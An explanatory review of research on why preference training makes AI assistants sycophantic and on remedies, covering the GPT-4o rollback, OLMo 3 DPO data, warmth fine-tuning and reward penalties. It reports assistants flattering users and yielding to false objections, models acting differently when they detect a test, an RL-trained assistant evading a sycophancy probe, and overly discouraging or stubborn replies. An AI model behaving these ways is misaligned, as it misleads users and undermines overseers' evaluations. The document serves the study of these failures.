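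OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of several reward signals. These cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give to replies. It also included more recent data and changes to ChatGPT's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

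This can happen without any change in what users like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.35 lower overall. With β at 5, training would cut the share of flattering replies from 30% to 7%. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, and the same training would raise that share from 30% to 41%.

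OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some felt the model was slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy |

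The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would in future block a launch over behavior problems, even if the user trials looked good.

The user trial bears most directly on preference data. These trials normally track thumbs ratings, usage, and people's choices between two replies shown side by side, and the results favored a model that OpenAI withdrew days later for flattering people. Users can evidently approve of a flattering assistant in a short trial. But OpenAI didn't publish the results for each measure, so it isn't clear whether people preferred the flattering replies in direct comparisons, or by how much.

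The thumbs signal is weaker evidence about comparison data, because users rate a single reply and, unlike HH-RLHF's annotators, have no instructions against rewarding falsehoods. OpenAI also hasn't said what its primary signal was made of. If that signal came partly from annotators' comparisons, comparison data may have been limiting the flattery rather than causing it.

It is also unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI says only that it "likely" amplified the shift, and hasn't published a version of the update trained without it. The two accounts also differ slightly. The first describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, whereas the second describes the reward based on them as an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had used thumbs data as an additional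 reward. He considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Sycophancy from neutral data

The explanations so far all depend on a reward that favors agreement or praise. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the assistant became more sycophantic even though the preference data showed no such bias.

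One study measured sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI released its training data and copies of the model from each stage of training. The study took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and had a user object in 11 different ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can check, left the rate about the same.

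Yet hardly anything in the DPO data resembles this situation. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and in just 11 of roughly 260,000 does the user correct a fact. Even there, the user is usually right, and both replies comply. Blank and colleagues also had a language model judge how often replies endorsed the user's stance, and compared the results:

| | Chosen replies | Rejected replies |
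|---|---|---|
| Reply endorses the user's stance | 5.93% | 6.41% |

When only one of the two replies endorsed the premise, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. By this measure, the dataset is close to what a developer worried about sycophancy would want.

The trouble seems to come from who wrote the replies. In half of the dataset, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every chosen reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected reply. They assumed the large model's replies would be better and didn't have anyone judge them. In the sycophancy test, the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one.

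DPO learns from any consistent difference between chosen and rejected replies, even if the labels were meant to reflect only the quality of the answers. If a large model writes all the chosen replies and a tiny one writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the reply's probability under the large model divided by its probability under the tiny one. An assistant trained on that reward becomes more like the large model and less like the tiny one in general, including in conversations unlike any in the dataset. The two models differ in how they give in to objections, so the training affects that behavior too.

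Several experiments support this explanation. The rate was 35% when the researchers trained only on the half of the data written by these two models, and 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's replies became the chosen ones. Swapping the labels isn't a practical remedy, since it also teaches the assistant to prefer worse answers. The researchers also trained 15 assistants on replies from different pairs of models. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair explained about three-quarters of the variation in how sycophantic the assistants became.

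Comparing the chosen replies with the rejected ones contributed substantially to the rise in sycophancy. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to imitate only the chosen replies, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. Six related methods that, like DPO, learn from both good and bad examples raised it at least as much.

Removing the pairs most responsible for the increase didn't help much either. Blank and colleagues searched for these pairs with a method that had worked well for another unwanted behavior, and removed up to 60,000 of them. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full increase, so the cause is spread thinly across the dataset, and inspecting individual pairs wouldn't reveal it.

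This is consistent with the formula for how agreement changes, which applies to any reward, including the one implicit in DPO. But it shows that the reward can't always be traced back to comparisons of agreement with correction. The OLMo 3 data contains almost no such comparisons in which a user objects to a correct answer, so the assistant extrapolated whatever it learned about objections.

Models produced the labels, so the result isn't evidence of what people prefer, but it could still matter for data that people judge. Larger and more capable models are often more sycophantic in this test, and people will often choose these models' replies because the answers are better. An assistant trained on those choices could also learn to give in to users.

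The effect should be weaker in such data, because the replies usually come from many models and any model's reply can win. In the other half of the OLMo 3 dataset, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models, and training on that half alone produced less than half of the full increase. In Tülu 3, another open model whose developers used only judged pairs, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those pairs with replies from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. They tested only this form of sycophancy and only assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently.

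### Training for warmth

Several habits can also occur together in one style of writing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound friendlier. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o make the replies warmer without changing their content, and trained the models on the results. They used supervised fine-tuning, not preference data. The models, which included Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, are now dated.

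The researchers then asked the models factual and medical questions, with and without personal remarks. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
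| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

The warm models answered less accurately even when users stated no belief to agree with. Roughly two-thirds of the 11-point increase in errors for users with false beliefs also appeared without the false belief, so only the rest is extra sycophancy. The effect was larger on medical questions (8.6 points) than on trivia (4.9 points).

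Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on any small dataset could damage a model by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and unemotional. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

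It is less certain that the rewriting changed only the tone. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and accuracy of each reply, but they compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes dropped a caveat to make a reply kinder, the models would have learned to do the same, and the results would partly reflect careless rewriting. Instructing three of the original models to be warm, without further training, also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

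Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to associate warmth with agreement from human writing, because people often soften the truth to be kind. If so, training an assistant on preference data that rewards only a warm tone could still make it agree with users more.

Preference data may not reward a warm tone. The chosen replies in the *HumT DumT* datasets were slightly less warm than the rejected ones by a similar measure of warmth, so training on those choices may counteract this effect. A company that trains its assistant to be friendly, as several do, would be adding the warmth deliberately.

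A warm reply can still be accurate. Few, if any, of the training examples in this experiment were designed to show a friendly assistant telling users they are wrong, and the researchers suggest that adding examples of warm but honest disagreement might help.

### Current assistants

Companies now report on sycophancy in system cards, which they publish with new models to describe the models' abilities and risks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more of what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Either fault could badly serve a user who shares a decent poem, so a lower sycophancy score doesn't always mean better feedback.

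A weakness of these tests is that models increasingly recognize them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioral audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The audits cover many behaviors, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes them. An assistant that is franker when it suspects a test would seem less sycophantic than it is.

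Data from real conversations doesn't have that problem. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, according to results that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

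Both Claude and the classifier would find it hard to check what users say on these subjects, so the 38% may include replies that other people would consider simply respectful.

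## Ways to stop the data from rewarding flattery

Developers can change how people compare replies, edit the stored choices, adjust the reward, or have a language model do the judging. Most ideas for collecting better comparisons are untested. Researchers have tried more of the other fixes, though usually on small models and sometimes on problems other than flattery.

### Collecting better comparisons

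Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators who represent a broader range of people, because their choices may better reflect objections to misplaced agreement. They didn't test this recommendation. Broader recruitment would work if the people missing from today's pools dislike flattery more than the people in them do. If most people like flattery a little, data from a broader pool will only reflect that preference more accurately.

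If the author-coupling conjecture of Shapira and colleagues is right, having someone other than the user judge the replies might help, though this is also untested. Someone has to pick a reply before the conversation can continue, so developers could let the user do that and pay other people to judge the saved pairs later. They would be paying for two judgments per pair, and the other judges could still share the user's mistake or choose flattery out of kindness.

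Helping annotators check facts should make them less likely to prefer an agreeable falsehood. DeepMind showed Sparrow's raters a passage from the web, but no published study seems to have measured flattery by comparing ratings of the same pairs with and without such help. Which replies annotators check may also matter. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a company that wants its assistant to look reliable to users who sometimes check the answers. If users check surprising answers more often, they check answers close to their own views less often. When the company advertises high enough accuracy, the assistant then does best by shifting its answers toward those views, even though nobody rewards agreement. If users check every answer equally often, the assistant exaggerates instead.

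The theory is about users, but annotators could create a similar problem. If they look up only the claims that surprise them, they will catch more errors in replies that contradict the user than in replies that agree. Checking both replies in every pair would avoid this, but each judgment would take longer.

Another problem is that an annotator who must choose between a kind falsehood and a rude truth can't reward kindness and truth together. Developers could make warmth and correctness vary independently. For the user who was taking leftover antibiotics for a cold, that would mean four replies:

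| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Sorry you're feeling so rough! Antibiotics won't help with a cold, though." | "You poor thing! Yes, they should clear it up." |
| Cold | "No. Antibiotics don't kill viruses." | "Yes. Take them." |

Suppose that, for the average annotator, being correct adds 1 to a reply's score and being warm adds 0.6. If annotators compare only a warm wrong reply with a cold correct one, the correct one wins 60% of the time. A reward model could fit that result with the true values, with 0.4 for correctness and 0 for warmth, or with 0.4 for coldness and 0 for correctness. If annotators also compare warm correct and cold wrong replies with these two, only the true values fit. The warm correct reply beats the cold correct one 65% of the time and the warm wrong one 73% of the time, so it gets the highest score.

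This would let a reward model separate the two preferences, though it wouldn't make annotators care less about warmth. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with traditional values, where deliberately varying the replies made training much more effective. But the replies have to differ in the relevant way. Community Alignment's replies were meant to express different values, yet 70% of the pairs tied on agreement.

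Movva and colleagues' method could help with this because its early steps don't use annotators' choices. Developers could find out how their replies differ, and generate new ones if necessary, before paying for any judgments. This should work fairly well for warmth. It would be less useful for correctness because the method doesn't use the prompt, so somebody would still have to verify the answers.

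### Correcting choices people have already made

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose auditing datasets by whether the user is right, how open the user is to disagreement and what the claim is about. Developers would then give some pairs more weight in training, so that the data doesn't reward agreement most when users need correction. The researchers audited three datasets this way but didn't train a model on reweighted data.

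Reweighting the data could reduce the reward for agreement. In the earlier hypothetical of 1,000 pairs, the reward model couldn't tell whether users were right, so it scored agreement 0.94 higher in every case. If each pair with a mistaken user counts four times, so that these pairs have the same total weight as those where the user is right, the gap falls to 0.41. A weight of 12 would remove the gap, but the reward model would then have no preference for agreement even when the user is right.

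Heavy weights also magnify labeling mistakes. The three language models that graded replies for this study flagged 42%, 32% and 31% of the same set of replies for inappropriate agreement, so the choice of grader would change which pairs get extra weight.

Reweighting can even increase flattery, because it helps only if annotators preferred the correction in the pairs that gain weight. Chatbot Arena's visitors preferred agreement most strongly when users made false moral or interpersonal claims. Giving more weight to pairs containing such claims would increase the reward for agreement.

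Where people chose the more flattering reply, developers could swap the chosen and rejected replies. Movva and colleagues tried this on a different problem, Arena visitors' votes against replies that refuse harmful requests. They swapped the replies in the 1,000 pairs that showed this most strongly and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, its accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original votes and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

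The researchers also recalculated Arena's ratings with flipped votes, and 16 of 30 assistants moved by at least 50 points. A single preference can evidently strongly influence a leaderboard.

Flipping may not work as well for flattery. A reader can usually recognize a refusal from the reply alone, but recognizing flattery requires knowing whether the user is right or whether their poem is any good. Flipping also makes the rejected reply an example to imitate, even if it has other flaws. The cause may not be confined to a few pairs either, because removing the pairs most responsible for sycophancy from the OLMo 3 data didn't help much.

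### Adding pairs in which flattery loses

Counterfactual data augmentation adds artificial comparisons to the preference data without changing the original choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither reply had the trait they wanted to discourage. They had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected reply, then labeled the original chosen reply as preferred over the rewritten one. For example, if neither reply to a question about exercise flattered the user, the rewritten reply might open by congratulating the user on an insightful question. The researchers then fine-tuned their reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

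Across the five traits, the average miscalibration rate, which is how often the reward models disagreed with the human verdict, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench were essentially unchanged, so the method had little measurable cost in general quality. But the average hides large differences between traits:

| Trait | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
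| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List formatting | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the increased disagreement on sycophancy as overcorrection. The reward models already chose the flattering reply less often than people did, and every new pair trained them to choose it even less. People had chosen it about half the time, so a reward model that never chose it would disagree with them on about half the pairs, and the rise to 44.4% brought the models closer to that level. The same training reduced disagreement on jargon and vagueness because the reward models had chosen replies with those traits far more often than people did.

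Some of the increase could be due to chance, because there were only 100 human verdicts for each trait. The increase also may not be bad. The miscalibration rate treats the human verdict as correct, but a developer who thinks people are too fond of flattery may want a reward model that scores flattery lower than they do. That developer would need to measure something else, such as whether users make better decisions after reading the replies.

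### Subtracting flattery from the reward

Instead of changing the data, developers can correct the score that a reward model produces. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Their probe gives each reply a sycophancy score, which is positive for sycophantic replies and negative for others. They then subtract it from the reward:

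corrected reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a gushing comment on a poem has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 3, while a balanced comment has a reward of 1.7 and a sycophancy score of −2. With λ at 0.1, the corrected rewards are 1.7 and 1.9, so the balanced comment ranks higher.

The probe needed only about 400 labeled examples. In some, the assistant agreed or disagreed with the user's opinion on a survey question. Training on these alone would have taught the probe to penalize all agreement, even with a user who says the Earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions about whether a movie review was positive or negative, and labeled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong.

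The researchers tested the penalty on comments about 300 poems, using best-of-N sampling with up to 32 comments. In each prompt, the user liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often comments became more positive when the user liked the poem and when the user disliked it. The positivity gap is the difference between these two rates. For the assistant Starling-LM, the rate was 70% when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 points.

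When UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on people's choices, picked the comments, the gap grew as it had more comments to pick from. With the penalty, the gap shrank. Starling-RM, which learned only from language models' judgments, reduced the gap even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

These results are promising, but they don't show whether the penalty makes responses worse in other ways. Papadatos and Freedman measured whether comments depended on the user's opinion, not whether they were useful or fair, and they left the trade-off with general performance to later work. Some of the probe's training examples involved poems, and the correct response to these was always neutral feedback, so the probe may penalize deserved praise when the user also likes the poem.

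Reinforcement learning is a harder test than best-of-N sampling, because the assistant can learn to write replies that get around the probe. *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford student project by Carneiro, reports that this happened when a similar probe was part of the reward. The probe's reading fell more than one standard deviation below the original model's, but a language model judging the replies found no significant change in deference. This was one small setup, and Carneiro doesn't conclude that such penalties are generally a bad idea.

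### How large a penalty has to be

Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that would stop training from making an assistant agree with mistaken users more often than it did before. Many assistants would meet that condition, including one that refused every request. The researchers look for the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, and they prove that there is exactly one. To get it, developers subtract λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a mistaken user:

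λ = (1/β) × log(average exp(βr) for agreeing replies / average exp(βr) for corrections)

As in their other formulas, a higher β means stronger training. If λ comes out negative, no penalty is necessary.

In the simplest case, the earlier example, an assistant agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction. The ratio in the formula is then e^(0.5β), so λ is 0.5 for any β. Because the penalty equals the reward gap, the assistant still agrees 30% of the time, however strong the training is.

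If scores vary within each group, the right penalty can differ from the gap between the averages. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, the averages differ by 0.85, but a penalty of 0.33 is enough when β is 1, and no penalty is needed when β is 2.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single penalty, λ, for all prompts. This keeps agreement with mistaken users from rising on average, though it can still rise on some prompts.

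Both versions apply only when the user is wrong, so developers need a reliable way to detect false premises as well as agreement. For example, an assistant might agree with a correct user in 90% of its replies before training, with the reward again favoring agreement by 0.5. With β at 5, ordinary training would raise agreement to 99%. If the detector wrongly marks the user's premise as false, the penalty cancels the reward gap and agreement stays at 90%, so the assistant still contradicts a correct user one time in ten. If the detector misses a false premise, no penalty applies and sycophancy grows as usual.

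A detector would be least reliable for claims that are hard to check, such as a user's account of a family quarrel. Shapira and colleagues add that users often imply a view without stating it, and that training a model against an imperfect detector risks teaching it to exploit the detector's errors.

They haven't tested their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman's results to support the version with a single λ, but that experiment measured comments on poems, and a user who likes a poem isn't stating a false premise.

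### Replacing people with a language model

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback based on explicit rules or a model's oversight, which might avoid annotators' biases. But LLM judges can rate flattery higher than people do, and someone still has to decide what the judge should reward.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how that decision affects an assistant. They started with 3,602 labels from a catalog of values that AI models had expressed in real conversations, and searched for ones that might cause trouble. A language model rated each value's risk of encouraging sycophancy from 1 to 5, and 2,072 scored at least 3. They kept 200 of these, favoring riskier and more common values. For each one, they asked the model which of two replies a judge who strongly prioritized that value would prefer in 20 test conversations. For all 200 values, the model picked the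 sycophantic reply more than half the time. They chose their final 20 from the values with the highest rates, including empathy, courtesy, supportiveness and social harmony.

Claude Opus then wrote two grading rubrics for each value, one that stressed the value and one that suppressed it in favor of its opposite. For each rubric, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, while another language model scored its replies against the rubric. They tested each copy on about 3,300 messages in which the user's claim was false, contested or impossible to verify.

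| Judge's rubric | Average rate of inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value | 36.93% |

The difference between the stressing and suppressing rubrics was 2.95 points and was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew throughout the 1,000 training steps, so longer training might have made it larger. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

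Some of the rubrics effectively rewarded sycophancy, although the instructions for writing them never mentioned it. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Reading the rubrics before training takes little effort, and a developer who did so would probably have deleted that criterion.

The suppressing rubrics, many of which told the judge to reward accuracy and corrections, reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral rubric. Asking a judge to reward honesty therefore had little effect here, though it might do more in a larger model or a longer run.

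The researchers selected values for their risk, so the 2.95 points don't estimate the effect of a typical rubric. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, stressing "self-expression" rather than suppressing it increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing "realistic expectations" or "intellectual objectivity" decreased it. The experiment also had no assistant trained on people's choices, so it doesn't show whether switching from people to a judge would help.

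### Stubborn and unkind assistants

Training an assistant not to give in to users can also make it ignore them when they are right. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn that existing remedies often lead models to reject correct statements and defend their own wrong answers.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both effects in four small open models. They used DPO to train the models on preference pairs that rewarded keeping a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. They checked how often the models gave up correct answers under pressure and how often they corrected wrong ones when shown a reference note with the evidence. They also tried adding pairs that rewarded changing an answer when there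 was evidence for the change. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Holding firm only: gives in to pressure | Holding firm only: accepts evidence | Both kinds of pairs: gives in to pressure | Both kinds of pairs: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
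| Checking factual claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, training on pairs that rewarded only firmness made the model give in to baseless objections less often, but it reduced the model's willingness to accept evidence even more. Adding the second kind of pair solved this problem, though in mathematics the model then gave in to pressure more often than before training. Across the four models and four sets of questions, training on both kinds failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of the 16 combinations.

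A test that counts only how often an assistant gives in would have missed the damage. Ma and colleagues also found that the two behaviors depend on many of the same model components, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

The problem also arises outside preference training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position the user endorses with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. It too finds a trade-off between reducing sycophancy and keeping models responsive to useful information. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the trade-off depends partly on reply length. When models had no room to finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed their ability to correct themselves. With enough room, the two effects were separable, and self-correction became the larger one.

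There is less evidence about whether these remedies remove kindness that users want. Anthropic's report of more "wet blanket" responses in Claude Sonnet 5 suggests the risk is real, although the company didn't say what caused them.

Some remedies make assistants less kind, which isn't necessary for correcting users. In the Meta experiment, the rubric that suppressed courtesy called for corrections "without softening language, even if it makes the user uncomfortable". The experiment also couldn't detect needless contradiction, because none of its test messages made a claim that the researchers had labeled valid.

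These are good reasons not to penalize agreement or praise in general. They are much weaker objections to pairs that rank a kind correction above either a kind falsehood or a rude correction, since together those pairs reward both warmth and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested adding examples of warm but honest disagreement for much the same reason. The idea is sensible but still needs to be tested with real annotators.

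People also differ in how much warmth they want, so developers could let the tone vary between users. In a similar approach to formatting, Movva and colleagues estimated each annotator's taste for paragraphs or lists from up to 16 conversations, which slightly improved their predictions of that person's choices. They recommend personalizing only low-risk features such as formatting, so that an assistant doesn't adapt to each user's politics.

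Giving an assistant a general description of the user is riskier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message and tested 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.
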